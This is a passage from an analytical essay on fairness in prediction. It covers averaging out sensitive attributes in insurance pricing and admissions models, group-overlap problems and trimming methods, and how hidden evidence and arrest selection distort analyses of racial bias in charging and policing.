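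The weights for the third come from two hypothetical pools with the same scores as the real one, one all women and the other all men. The committee would have admitted 32% of the all-female pool (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) and 56% of the all-male pool. These rates average 45% if men have 54.2% of the weight and women 45.8%. This is the only solution with two groups, but with more groups many sets of weights produce the right total, and Lindholm and colleagues choose the set closest to the real shares, as measured by relative entropy. This correction raises predictions most where the sensitive attribute matters most, which in the table is among high scorers.

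In their simulated portfolio of 100,000 policies, the shortfall was only about 0.2%, and the insurer could remove it by raising the weight on women from 45.05% to 45.64%. They argue that an insurer may use sex to estimate the total cost of the portfolio, because discrimination can arise only when the insurer divides that cost among customers.

Prices that cover total claims do not necessarily cover the claims of each class of customer. The 157 smokers in the small example made 0.229 claims per policy, but their adjusted price covers only 0.200. Non-smokers made 0.176 and pay for 0.184. A competitor using the blind price could charge non-smokers less and leave the first insurer with the smokers. This is adverse selection, in which a price attracts the customers it undercharges. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by the same four actuaries, acknowledges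 that non-discriminatory prices typically do not match claims within each price class, and lists adverse selection as a subject for further work. Adverse selection seems to me a stronger argument for a common rule across the market than for the blind price, because a single insurer that averages out sex can lose business to rivals that do not.

### Legal requirements and the debate over them

EU law bars insurers from pricing by sex. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing* that the ban covers both direct and indirect use. The blind price, which leaves sex out, avoids direct use, but whether it avoids indirect use depends on what counts as indirect discrimination. In their 2022 account, indirect discrimination occurs when the insurer can infer sex from other attributes and a protected group is systematically disadvantaged. Averaging over sex removes the inference.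 If there is no disadvantage, the law may not require this adjustment, though Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their definitions match those of any particular jurisdiction.

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to averaging is that it uses the protected attribute to fit the model. Yang and Dobbie report that all commonly used predictive algorithms exclude race, consistent with the mainstream view that using it violates the Equal Protection Clause. They challenge that view and propose two alternatives. One fits the model with race included, then sets race to the same average value for everyone when predicting. The other fits the model on white people only and applies it to everyone, which amounts to putting all the weight on one group. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, list a similar idea among possible remedies for proxy discrimination, which is to require firms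 to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables.

All of these proposals need data on the protected attribute. Insurers usually know a customer's sex, but questions about religion or sexual orientation would seem intrusive, and some customers would not answer truthfully. The blind price avoids this problem because it does not use the attribute. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by Lindholm and colleagues, reduces the problem by training a network when only some customers have disclosed the attribute. The 2025 work on privatized attributes covers insurers that receive the attribute only in a form altered to protect privacy.

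Another dispute is about whether prices should satisfy group fairness criteria, which compare whole groups. The best known, statistical parity, requires the same distribution of prices for women and men. The adjusted predictor fails it whenever X differs between the groups, as the 37% and 51% admission rates show. In their discussion paper, Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which sex does not help the insurer predict average claims once it knows X. The best-estimate, blind and adjusted prices are then identical, and few people would call them discriminatory. Yet they fail statistical parity and two other common criteria, equalized odds and predictive parity. The failure of predictive parity depends on the attribute in the example affecting how much claims vary but not their average, while the failure of statistical parity is more general.

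They also object that statistical parity could forbid one company from using an attribute that another may use, only because the two have different customers. This is fair, but the adjusted price also depends on a company's customers. Two insurers with identical claims experience for every kind of customer would quote different prices if one had proportionally more women, unless a regulator fixed the weights.

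A more basic objection to both the adjusted and blind predictors is that when the target is a real outcome and S helps predict it, giving both groups the same prediction at each x means knowingly overestimating one group and underestimating the other. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Averaging over sex does the same. Insurance law accepts such errors for the sake of shared costs, but they are harder to defend when they result in longer detention.

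Recent actuarial work mostly develops alternatives to the simple average. Araiza Iturria and colleagues (2024) separate the causal routes by which a sensitive attribute affects claims, so that an insurer can block some and keep others. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) changes the probabilities the insurer uses to calculate prices, and combines the results when there are several protected attributes. The title of *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) presents fairness as a matter of degree.

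### Is the adjusted predictor the most accurate fair one?

Wang and colleagues claim that their predictor is accurate as well as equal in its treatment. Their Theorem 1 is meant to establish that it is the most accurate predictor that satisfies their equal opportunity criterion. In the abstract of the 2023 version, they similarly claim that the predictor's decisions capture the historical data "as well as possible" while being provably fair.

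The attribute-blind predictor also satisfies the criterion, because changing an applicant's sex while keeping the score the same cannot change a prediction that never uses sex. For the 1,000 applicants, the blind predictor is more accurate than the adjusted one, which could not happen if the theorem held for the applicants in the records. Counting an admission as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average squared error is 0.197 for the blind predictor and 0.200 for the adjusted one.

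The discrepancy comes from the weights in the proof. Suppose we must choose a single prediction q for everyone with score x, and want it to be close to the fitted rates for both sexes. Write p_s for the rate P(D=1 | s, x) and w_s for the weight on group s, with weights that add up to one. We then minimize

Σ_s w_s (p_s − q)²

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = Σ_s w_s p_s, so the best prediction is the weighted average of the rates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fitted rates to q, another common measure of distance between probabilities, has the same minimizer. Once the rates are fitted, the best prediction under either measure therefore depends only on the weights w_s.

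Wang and colleagues use w_s = P(s) at every x, and the minimizer is the adjusted predictor:

Σ_s P(D=1 | s, x) P(s) = f(x)

But accuracy on the real population is an average over the joint distribution of S and X. Among people with score x, group s has a share of P(s | x), so this is the weight its errors should get. The minimizer is then

Σ_s P(D=1 | s, x) P(s | x) = P(D=1 | x)

which is the attribute-blind predictor. For high scorers, the proof weights women and men equally and arrives at 0.65. The actual high scorers are 100 women and 300 men, and the single prediction that fits them best is 0.725.

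Lindholm and colleagues correctly state that, among all insurance prices based on X alone, the blind price has the smallest average squared difference from both the claims and the best-estimate price. The adjusted predictor can do as well, for example when S and X are independent, but not better.

The theorem holds for a different population with the same shares of women and men but no association between sex and score. Pearl's intervention creates this population by setting scores from outside, and it is also the imagined portfolio in the actuaries' definition. Such a population could arise if better access to test preparation removed the difference in scores. If the committee went on judging applicants as before, the adjusted predictor would then forecast its decisions better than a blind predictor fitted to the old records.

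For today's applicants, the blind predictor is more accurate because it uses the score to guess sex, and therefore whom the committee favored. A university trying to remove that preference has no reason to want this extra accuracy. The argument for the adjusted predictor is that it isolates how the committee used the score, which necessarily makes it somewhat less accurate.

### Accuracy on Adult, German credit and COMPAS

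Wang and colleagues also compared the two predictors on three public datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Adult contains US census records and asks whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German credit classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. COMPAS contains records of Florida defendants and the scores that a commercial risk tool gave them. The accuracy figures, in percent, were

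| Dataset | Adjusted predictor | Attribute-blind predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 77.4 | 77.3 |
| German credit | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| COMPAS | 25.6 | 25.6 |

The COMPAS figures are probably so low because the target was the tool's 1-to-10 score rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

The adjusted predictor does better on two datasets and equally well on the third, but this is not clear support for the theorem. If a predictor answers yes whenever the probability is above one half, the most accurate rule based on X alone applies that cutoff to the true P(D=1 | x). The blind predictor estimates this probability, so with enough data and a model that fits well, it would do at least as well as the adjusted one. A lead for the adjusted predictor has to come from chance, a poorly fitting model or some other way of turning probabilities into answers.

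Chance could easily explain the largest difference. On a test set of 300 German applicants, 1.1 percentage points would be about three people. If the two predictors disagreed about 15 of the 300 and each was equally likely to be right, one of them would finish at least three ahead about 60% of the time. Even if all 1,000 applicants were in the test, the lead would be only 11 people. For Adult, rounding could account for much of the 0.1-point difference.

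Both predictors also do poorly on the German data. In the full file, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so calling every applicant a good risk would be right 70% of the time. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so guessing that for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, close to the reported 77%.

Accuracy can miss differences between the predictors' probabilities. In the admissions table, both predictors put high scorers above one half and low scorers below it, so they give the same answer for every applicant. Both are right about 730 of the 1,000, even though their probabilities differ by up to 7.5 points. A measure that uses the probabilities, such as squared error, can detect this difference.

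The results suggest that averaging out the sensitive attribute lost little accuracy on these datasets compared with leaving it out. They cannot show that averaging made the predictions fairer, since both methods treat people with the same X alike. To see whether the adjustment removed a proxy effect, an analyst would have to compare how much each predictor relies on the attributes correlated with S, as in the smoking example, where the surcharges are 0.053 and 0.016.

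## Admissions records in which some combinations of group and score are missing

In the table of 1,000 applicants, high scorers have an adjusted chance of admission of 0.65. Half of the weight in that average goes to the admission rate of 100 high-scoring women, of whom the committee admitted 50. Changing the table shows what happens to the adjusted chance when high-scoring women are scarce, absent or always rejected.

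### Four high-scoring women, or none

Suppose only four of the 500 women scored high, and the committee admitted two of them. The men's rows stay the same. The women's rate is still 0.50 and f(high) is still 0.65, but the women's rate now depends on four decisions. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25

The women's admission rate has a weight of one half, so with four women it contributes 0.125 to the standard error of f(high). With 100 women it would contribute 0.025. The rate for the 300 men contributes only about 0.012 in either case. If the committee had admitted one more of the four women, the adjusted chance of admission for all 304 high scorers would have risen from 0.65 to 0.775.

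Now suppose no woman scored high. The sum becomes

f(high) = r × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5

where r is the rate at which the committee would have admitted high-scoring women. The file has no information about r, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so f(high) could be anything from 0.40 to 0.90. Having four women is only slightly better than having none. An exact 95% confidence interval for a rate based on two admissions in four runs from 0.07 to 0.93, which puts f(high) between 0.43 and 0.87.

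The attribute-blind predictor has no such gap, because a group with no high scorers gets no weight in its prediction for high scores. That prediction is therefore the men's rate of 0.80, and a woman who scores high next year will get 0.80 too. The university may be happy with that result, but it should know that it is assuming the men's rate applies to women, since its records include no high-scoring women. It could make the same assumption openly by putting all the weight on men, which also gives 0.80.

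### High-scoring women whom the committee never admitted

A file can also contain 100 high-scoring women, all of them rejected. Attribute overlap still holds, but the women's admission rate is zero:

f(high) = 0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

This estimate is valid and quite precise. Even if the committee would have admitted 3% of such women in the long run, f(high) would be only 0.415.

| High-scoring women in the file | Their admission rate | Adjusted chance for all high scorers |
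|---|---|---|
| 100, of whom 50 admitted | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4, of whom 2 admitted | 0.50 | 0.65, with a standard error of 0.13 |
| None | unknown | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| 100, none admitted | 0 | 0.40 |

The number 0.40 appears in both of the last two rows, as the lowest possible value when there are no high-scoring women and as the answer when there are 100 rejected women.

The answer is also uncomfortable because the committee shut out high-scoring women, yet the formula halves the predicted chance of admission for high-scoring men, from 0.80 to 0.40, and gives women the same 0.40. The blind predictor would give everyone at that score 0.60, because women are only a quarter of the high scorers. So when a committee has treated a group badly at scores where that group is rare, averaging over population shares lowers the prediction more than leaving sex out does. A university that sees the exclusion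 of women as the whole problem should use weights that favor the men's rate, for the reasons given when we built the predictor.

The file with 100 rejected women does fail decision overlap, but that matters only for forecasting grades.

### Rare combinations and impossible ones

A sample of 500 women may include no high scorers even when some exist. If 0.6% of women score high, this will happen about one time in twenty. Filling the gap with new records could take a while, because at a rate of four high scorers in 500 women, the university would need the files of 12,500 women to find 100.

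Collecting more files will not produce records of men who attended girls' schools, and it isn't clear what the university would be asking about such a man. The practical solution is to change the column, for example by recording whether the applicant's school was single-sex. Both men and women can have attended single-sex schools, so the average is defined again. However, the predictor can no longer distinguish girls' schools from boys' schools, even if the committee did.

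Some gaps come from rules that have since changed. If a mathematics prize was open only to boys until 2020, older files contain no women who won it, though newer files may include some. Pooling the years can then fill the gap, but the admission rate for female winners will reflect only the recent committee's decisions, while the rate for male winners will also reflect the old committee's.

### How a fitted model fills the gap

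Someone counting applicants by hand would notice an empty row, but someone fitting a model probably would not. If the committee admitted 100 of the 500 women in the file where all the women scored low, those women had odds of admission of 1 to 4. Among men, a high score multiplies the odds by six, from 2 to 3 (a 0.4 chance) to 4 to 1 (a 0.8 chance). The logistic regression that Wang and colleagues use as their example has one coefficient for score and one for sex, so it multiplies the women's odds by six as well. This gives high-scoring women odds of 6 to 4, or a 0.60 chance. The adjusted chance is then 0.70, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from an estimate based on data.

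The model's standard error for f(high) makes this worse. It is about 0.036, less than a third of what we calculated for the file that contained four high-scoring women. It is so small because the calculation relies on the assumption that a high score multiplies the odds by the same factor for both sexes, which we cannot check in a file with no high-scoring women.

Other models fit the file just as well:

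| Model | Chance for high-scoring women | f(high) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that splits on sex first | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A high score doubles the chance of admission | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression: a high score multiplies the odds by six | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A high score cuts the chance of rejection to a third | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Decision tree that splits on score first | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A decision tree sorts people into groups with a series of questions and predicts the average outcome in each final group. If the first question is about score, every high scorer lands in a group of only men, and if it is about sex, every woman lands in a group of only low scorers.

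All five models reproduce the three admission rates in the file exactly, so testing them on more applicants of the same three kinds cannot distinguish between them. Agreement between models is also weak evidence. Logistic regression and ordinary linear regression both predict an admission rate of 0.60 for high-scoring women, the linear model by adding the men's gain of 40 percentage points to the low-scoring women's rate of 0.20. The committee in the original table admitted only half of its high-scoring women. Adding an interaction term, which would let the effect of score differ by sex, does not help because the file has no high-scoring women from which to estimate it.

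Wang and colleagues' simulation has few missing combinations of group and score, so it barely tests how the method handles them. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and men get two extra points, up to the maximum, so men are missing only below a score of 2 and women only at exactly 100. If the advantage were 60 points, no man would score below 60, and every adjusted chance in that range would depend on extrapolation. The predictor would still look good in the simulation because the simulated committee follows a logistic rule of the same form as the fitted model, but a real committee might not follow such a rule.

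Estimating beyond the observed values (extrapolation) is riskier than estimating between them (interpolation). If women scored 80 and 90 but never 85, most models will give similar rates for women at 85, but if no woman scored above 70, the models' rates can diverge. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a check by King and Zeng that distinguishes extrapolation from interpolation across several attributes at once. The check draws each group's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all of its members, and tests whether the other group's members lie inside it. With one score, the hull is the range from lowest to highest. With many attributes, people usually fall outside the other group's hull, so few datasets pass.

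Fairness tests that work by changing an input have the same weakness. In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) switch a sensitive attribute in a model's input and measure how much the distribution of its predictions changes. They assume overlap but acknowledge that many combinations of attributes may lack data. A model can still produce predictions for combinations that never occurred, but these are extrapolations that depend on the form the analyst chose for the model. The model could therefore look fair or unfair because of that choice.

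### Many attributes

A single column can violate attribute overlap. The Adult income file, one of the datasets on which Wang and colleagues tested their predictor, has a household relationship column with values that include "husband" and "wife". If an analyst keeps this column, the adjusted predictor requires income data for women recorded as husbands, but the file contains practically no such women.

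Many weak clues together have the same effect. Suppose X consists of yes-or-no attributes that 60% of men and 40% of women have, each independent of the others within each sex. With one attribute, the best guess at a person's sex is right 60% of the time. With 25 it is right 85% of the time, and with 100 about 98%. A typical man has 60 of the 100 attributes. Each one he has multiplies the odds that he is a man by 1.5, and each one he lacks divides them by 1.5, so his record gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. A woman could have the same record, but the university would have to search thousands of such files to find one.

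D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out what this implies in general. They write about treatments, but the mathematics is the same with a group in the treatment's place. They study strict overlap, which requires every person's chance of being in either group to be at least some fixed number η, such as 0.1:

η ≤ P(s | x) ≤ 1 − η

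Ordinary overlap only requires these chances to be above zero, which is enough to define an estimate but not to make it stable. Under strict overlap, no method can guess a person's group from X with accuracy above 1 − η, because even the best guess about each person is wrong with probability at least η. The analyst can therefore test the assumption by trying to predict S from X. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on new applicants, strict overlap cannot hold with η = 0.1.

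Their main theorem limits how much the groups can differ on average across the attributes. With two groups of equal size, η = 0.1 and 100 yes-or-no attributes that are unrelated within each group, the average difference between the groups' rates can be at most about 13 percentage points, and with 400 attributes at most 7. The 20-point differences in the example above are therefore too large for strict overlap, although none of them would look alarming alone. The limit is looser if the attributes are strongly correlated, because each attribute then adds little information to the others.

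*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding attributes generally makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but also makes group or treatment easier to predict. A university that adds a column for each applicant's school removes one hidden influence on scores and decisions, but it also splits its applicants into smaller cells, many of which contain only one sex. In the experiments of *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026), the error caused by missing common support was smaller with larger samples and fewer attributes.

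The university may need less overlap if it knows how the committee made its decisions. Suppose the committee turned forty columns into a single points total and looked only at that total and the applicant's sex. The university then needs women and men at each total, not at each combination of columns. D'Amour and colleagues discuss this kind of assumption, that a summary of the attributes captures everything that matters for the outcome. They also discuss assuming a constant effect. If the committee favored men by the same number of percentage points at every score, the university could measure the preference among low scorers, where it is 20 percentage points, and subtract it from the men's rate at high scores. That gives women 0.60, the same answer as the linear regression. In the original table the preference at high scores was 30 percentage points, so the assumption would have been wrong.

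The university can also drop columns that reveal sex but did not affect the decisions, such as first names. This restores overlap with no downside if the committee ignored those columns. But if it treated some names as a sign of social class, dropping the column removes from the data something that influenced its decisions.

### Checking for overlap

The usual way to check overlap is to estimate P(s | x), a propensity score that treats group membership as the treatment, and compare its distribution in the two groups. Researchers can't assign people to a race, but Li (2023) argues in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis* that the score is still useful for controlled descriptive comparisons between racial groups.

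*Moving toward best practice when using propensity score weighting* (2025) applies the check to MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. When White and Asian participants were compared, most White participants had propensity scores above 0.9, while Asian participants' scores clustered between 0.8 and 0.9. The scores of White and Hispanic participants overlapped more.

Such scores depend on the sizes of the groups as well as on their attributes. Suppose 5% of applicants belong to a minority whose test scores are distributed exactly like everyone else's. Every applicant's chance of belonging to the minority is 0.05, so a rule requiring at least 0.1 would exclude every record, even though no combination of group and test score is missing. P(s) / P(s | x) is a better measure for the adjusted predictor. It is the weight a group gets in the formula divided by the group's share of the people at x.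 This ratio is 1 everywhere in the example. For the four high-scoring women it is 0.5 / 0.013, or about 38.

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, avoided a fixed cutoff in their study of deaths in intensive care. They compared Indigenous patients with others in Australia, and African-American with White patients at a Boston hospital. The Australian data covered about a million patients, 3.7% of them Indigenous. For each patient, they took the smaller of the probabilities of belonging to each of the two groups. When they removed the 1% to 5% of patients with the lowest values and repeated the analysis, their breakdown of the difference in death rates barely changed. They also used a statistical test that sets an upper limit on the smallest probability remaining in the data. A limit below the cutoff they had used would mean that some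 overlap problem remained, but this did not happen at any cutoff in either country.

This is a careful check for an average over all patients, but a predictor needs a stricter one. If a few dozen patients in a million have no counterparts in the other group, the average hardly changes, but each of them would still receive a prediction unsupported by data from that group.

The stage at which the analyst plots overlap also matters. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of minority and nonminority drivers on an online platform, reports substantial common support, with the most common propensity scores near 0.20 for minority drivers and 0.10 for the rest. But the plotted sample excludes drivers with scores below 0.05 or above 0.95, and the curves use overlap weights, which reduce the influence of drivers with extreme scores. If the scores are accurate, these weights make the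 two curves identical, however poor the original overlap. A plot of the scores before trimming and weighting would be a stronger test of overlap.

### Trimming and overlap weights

When overlap is poor, researchers often trim the data by dropping people whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out which people to drop to estimate an average effect as precisely as possible. Dropping people shrinks the sample, but those with extreme scores add more noise than information. For a wide range of distributions, keeping only people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 comes close to the best rule.

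The losses can be severe. Crump and colleagues applied their method to a well-known dataset on job training, in which most of the comparison group looked nothing like the trainees. It kept 312 of 2,675 people. D'Amour and colleagues show that such losses are unavoidable when groups are easy to tell apart. Everyone who survives trimming at η has at least a probability η of being misclassified, so

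share kept ≤ (1 − accuracy) / η

With the 100 attributes above, the best guess at a person's sex is wrong about 2% of the time, so trimming at 0.1 can keep at most about a fifth of the applicants. In that example it would keep about 6%.

Trimming also changes which people the estimate describes. Crump and colleagues say they have no intrinsic interest in the people who remain, and study them because the full population is too hard to learn about. A researcher can report an average effect for those people and describe who they are, but a university has to decide about everyone who applies. In the file with four high-scoring women, women are 1.3% of the high scorers, so the 0.1 rule removes all 304 high scorers, men included. The resulting predictor covers only low scorers, which makes it of little use to a selective university. The university would need another procedure for high scorers,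 such as having people read their files.

Trimming can make the estimate worse even for researchers who accept a smaller population. Many researchers use doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of the propensity score and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) show in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* that trimming removes this protection. In one simulation with a correct propensity model and a wrong outcome model, about 94% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect without trimming. That share fell to 71% after trimming at 0.05 and to 34% after trimming at 0.10.

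Ma and colleagues trim the data, then add back an estimate of what the trimmed people would have contributed, based on a curve fitted to the data. This leaves the original question unchanged. In an analysis of retirement savings, the standard method estimated that joining a savings plan reduced people's financial assets by $13,042, largely because two people had weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864. Ma and colleagues also apply the method to the gap in test scores between Black and White children at age two. The correction assumes that every combination is possible, so it can help with rare combinations but not with impossible ones, such as men from girls' schools.

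Overlap weights are a form of trimming that drops nobody and requires no cutoff. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) proposed them, and Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) review later work in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*. Each person's weight is the probability, given their record, of being in the other group. A woman whose record is found mostly among women therefore counts for less than one whose record is equally common among men. When the propensity score comes from a logistic regression, the weighted groups have exactly the same average on every attribute in the regression.

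Suppose the university wants to know how strongly the committee favored men on average. The preference was 30 points among high scorers and 20 among low scorers. In the file with four high-scoring women, high scorers are 30% of all applicants, so the population average is 23 points, with a standard error of about 8. Overlap weights give high scorers only 2.7% of the weight, which lowers the average to 20 points and the standard error to about 4. But this estimate describes low scorers almost exclusively, so it would barely change if the committee had been far more biased among high scorers.

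Lu and colleagues recommend publishing a table of the weighted population's characteristics, so that readers can see whom the result describes. They also suggest reporting both averages, since a large difference between them can indicate poor overlap or an effect that varies between people. These precautions are sensible, but Ma and colleagues are more critical of changing the question to one that is easier to estimate.

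More basically, overlap weights improve an average over many values of X, but the adjusted predictor f(x) is a separate number for each x. If no woman scored high, we can't learn how the committee would have treated a high-scoring woman by reweighting the low scorers.

Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, use overlap weights to train a neural network. They penalize the network for the average effect of race or sex on its predictions, measured in the overlap population. In predicting reoffending, for example, this population consists mainly of people whose records would be unsurprising in either racial group. They argue that this population is more relevant to policy than one full of people who are atypical of their own group. However, the penalty does little to prevent unfair predictions for people whose records are common in only one group, and the fairness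 score would not reveal the problem.

### Bounds and new records

The university can report the range of possible values for f(x) instead of filling the gap. If one group is missing at x, the lowest possible value is the weighted sum over the groups that are present, and the highest is that sum plus the missing group's population share. The width of the range therefore equals that share, so it is 50 percentage points if the missing group makes up half the population and 4 points if it makes up 4%. The range is narrow for a small group because that group's treatment has little effect on the adjusted value.

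The range from 0.40 to 0.90 may be enough for the decision at hand. The adjusted chance for low scorers is 0.30, so high scorers rank above them whatever the missing rate is. A university that fills its places from the top of a ranking would not need to know the missing rate unless it had to compare high scorers with another category of applicant whose chance was 0.60.

Assumptions about the committee can narrow the range. If a high score never hurt a woman's chances, the admission rate for high-scoring women was at least 0.20, the rate for low-scoring women. If the committee never preferred a woman to a man with the same score, the rate for high-scoring women was at most 0.80. Under both assumptions, f(high) is between 0.50 and 0.80. The two decision trees gave exactly these endpoints, so an analyst who used either one would have reported an extreme case without knowing it.

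Bounds can also allow for hidden causes, but they are then much wider. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) gives limits on the direct effect of sex on admission to a university department when something unrecorded may influence both the choice of department and the decision. If we put test scores in place of departments and apply the same formula to the original table, which has no missing combinations, the committee's preference for men at high scores could be anything from −42 to +78 points. The width of the interval is

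2 − P(x | man) − P(x | woman)

which is 1.2 here, because 60% of men and 20% of women scored high. Values that are rare in either group therefore produce wide bounds even when overlap holds.

The remaining option is to collect more data. Records from earlier years or similar universities may include high-scoring women, and the university could use them if those committees judged applicants in the same way. The university could also create the missing cases by having its committee judge made-up applications. If it mixed 25 invented files of high-scoring women with the real ones, the standard error of their admission rate would be at most 0.10, and they would contribute at most 0.05 to the standard error of f(high). However, the committee's members might judge differently if they suspected a test, and the present members may not share the preferences of those who made the old decisions. This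 approach works only for imitating the committee's decisions, not for predicting first-year grades, because invented applicants have no grades.

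## Prosecutors' charging decisions: hidden causes, filtered records and what it means to change race

After police make an arrest, prosecutors in the United States decide whether to bring charges. They work mainly from a file with the arresting officer's report and the suspect's criminal record. A prosecutor's office could fit a model to its past decisions and average out race, as the university averages out sex. D is now the decision to charge, S is race, and X is whatever the office's dataset records about a case.

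A prosecutor's office knows much less about its own records than Wang and colleagues knew about their simulated admissions. Prosecutors may have acted on facts that nobody entered in the dataset, and the police decided who was in it.

### Evidence missing from the dataset

Suppose the dataset records whether the officer alleged a serious or a lesser offense, but not how strong the evidence was. Strong evidence makes officers more likely to allege a serious offense and prosecutors more likely to charge. This adds a backdoor path to the graph, X ← U → D, where U is the strength of the evidence. Averaging over race does not block this path, because race is not on it.

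Take 1,000 Black and 1,000 white suspects, with strong evidence against half of each group. The prosecutors charge 80% of suspects when the evidence is strong and 20% when it is weak, and ignore both race and the alleged offense. The officers allege a serious offense against white suspects in 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones. Against Black suspects they do so in 90% and 40%. The dataset then contains

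| Group | Allegation | Suspects | Charged | Charging rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | serious | 650 | 400 | 0.615 |
| Black | lesser | 350 | 100 | 0.286 |
| White | serious | 500 | 340 | 0.680 |
| White | lesser | 500 | 160 | 0.320 |

The prosecutors charged 500 people in each group. They were not harsher on white suspects, although they appear to be at both levels of allegation. Nor did they give the allegation much weight, although they appear to. Officers made serious allegations against Black suspects more readily, so the evidence behind those allegations was weaker on average.

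The adjusted predictor gives 0.65 for a serious allegation and 0.30 for a lesser one. For the same 2,000 people, it would recommend charging about 527 Black suspects and 475 white ones. The software would turn the officers' exaggeration into a racial gap in charging that the prosecutors had avoided. A predictor that leaves out race gives almost the same result, 525 and 475. If the dataset included the evidence, either predictor would depend only on the evidence and would recommend charging 500 people from each group.

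### Records that begin with an arrest

Hidden evidence can be a problem even if officers never exaggerate. The dataset contains only people who were arrested, and both race and evidence can influence an arrest (S → arrest ← U). Arrest is therefore a collider, like hiring in the interview example, so race and evidence can be associated among arrested people even if they were unrelated among the people the police stopped.

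Suppose the police stop 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people and have strong evidence against half of each group. They arrest everyone in the strong cases, but in the weak cases they arrest 60% of the Black suspects and 20% of the white ones. This time the prosecutors are biased too. They charge white suspects at the same rates as before, 80% in strong cases and 20% in weak ones, but charge Black suspects at 90% and 30%.

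| Group | Arrested | Strong evidence | Charged | Share of arrested people charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 800 | 500 | 540 | 67.5% |
| White | 600 | 500 | 420 | 70.0% |

A bias of 10 percentage points against Black suspects now looks like slight leniency toward them.

If the dataset has no other columns, the adjusted predictor gives everyone the same 69% chance of a charge. If the dataset also recorded the strength of the evidence, the predictor would give 86% in strong cases and 26% in weak ones, an average of 63% for Black suspects and 76% for white suspects. Giving everyone the same 69% chance therefore raises the charging rate for Black suspects from 63% to 69%, because the police arrested a larger share of them on weak evidence.

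### Can biased stops hide biased force?

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) makes this argument about police use of force. Its unit of analysis is an encounter, meaning an officer's sighting of a civilian, but police records contain only the encounters that led to a stop. In the paper's example, officers detain white people only for serious crimes such as assault, but detain minorities whatever they are doing. Because officers use force more often against people committing assaults, the records would show force against a larger share of the white people stopped than of the minorities stopped, and an analyst might conclude that the police were biased against white people.

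Adding columns to the data helps only if they capture what made the officer suspicious. The records include some stops of minority civilians that would have happened to anyone and some that would not have happened to a white person, and nobody can tell them apart.

Let ρ be the share of minority stops that the police would not have made if the civilian had been white. If they never stop a white person whom they would have ignored as a minority, and race is otherwise as good as random across encounters, then the average effect of race on the minorities they stopped is

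(minority rate of force − white rate of force) + ρ × white rate of force

The last term corrects for the fact that a person whom the police do not stop faces no force. The same reasoning works for arrests and charges. In the example above, 200 of the 800 Black suspects would have avoided arrest if they had been white, so ρ is 0.25 and the effect is

(0.675 − 0.70) + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.15

We can check this by counting. The prosecutors charged 540 of those 800 people. They would have charged 420 if all 800 had been white from the start, a rate 15 percentage points lower.

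Stop records alone give almost no information about ρ. Knox and colleagues took values of 0.32 for Black and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians from earlier research on New York's pedestrian stops. With these values, they estimated that 39% of the recorded uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, whereas an ordinary comparison gave 10%. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that one table had used 0.35 for both groups. Correcting this changed the table's figures slightly but did not change the conclusions.

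They conclude that ordinary comparisons understate discrimination. This conclusion also assumes that officers are at least as likely to use force in stops they would make regardless of race as in discriminatory stops. That is plausible if they stop suspects of any race for assault but discriminate in stops for jaywalking, but the assumption can fail in other settings. Suppose there are 500 strong and 500 weak cases against suspects of each race. Police arrest 60% of both races in the weak cases, but in the strong cases they arrest every Black suspect and only half of the white suspects. The arrested group then includes 500 strong and 300 weak cases against Black suspects, and 250 strong and 300 weak cases against white suspects. If prosecutors ignored race and charged 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, they would charge 58% of the arrested Black suspects and 47% of the arrested white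 suspects, and an analyst comparing those rates would find discrimination by prosecutors where there was none.

The average effect of race also depends on the population studied. Zhao, Keele and colleagues prove in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) that the average effect among people already stopped can have the opposite sign from the bias in both stops and force. Suppose that minorities are 10% of encounters. In 30% of encounters the police would stop only a minority civilian, in 20% only a white one, and in the rest nobody. They use force on 50% of the minorities they stop and 40% of the white people they stop. Both decisions are biased against minorities. But most people in the records are white, and none of them would have been stopped, or subjected to force, if they had been minorities. Among recorded stops, being a minority therefore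 appears to reduce force on average.

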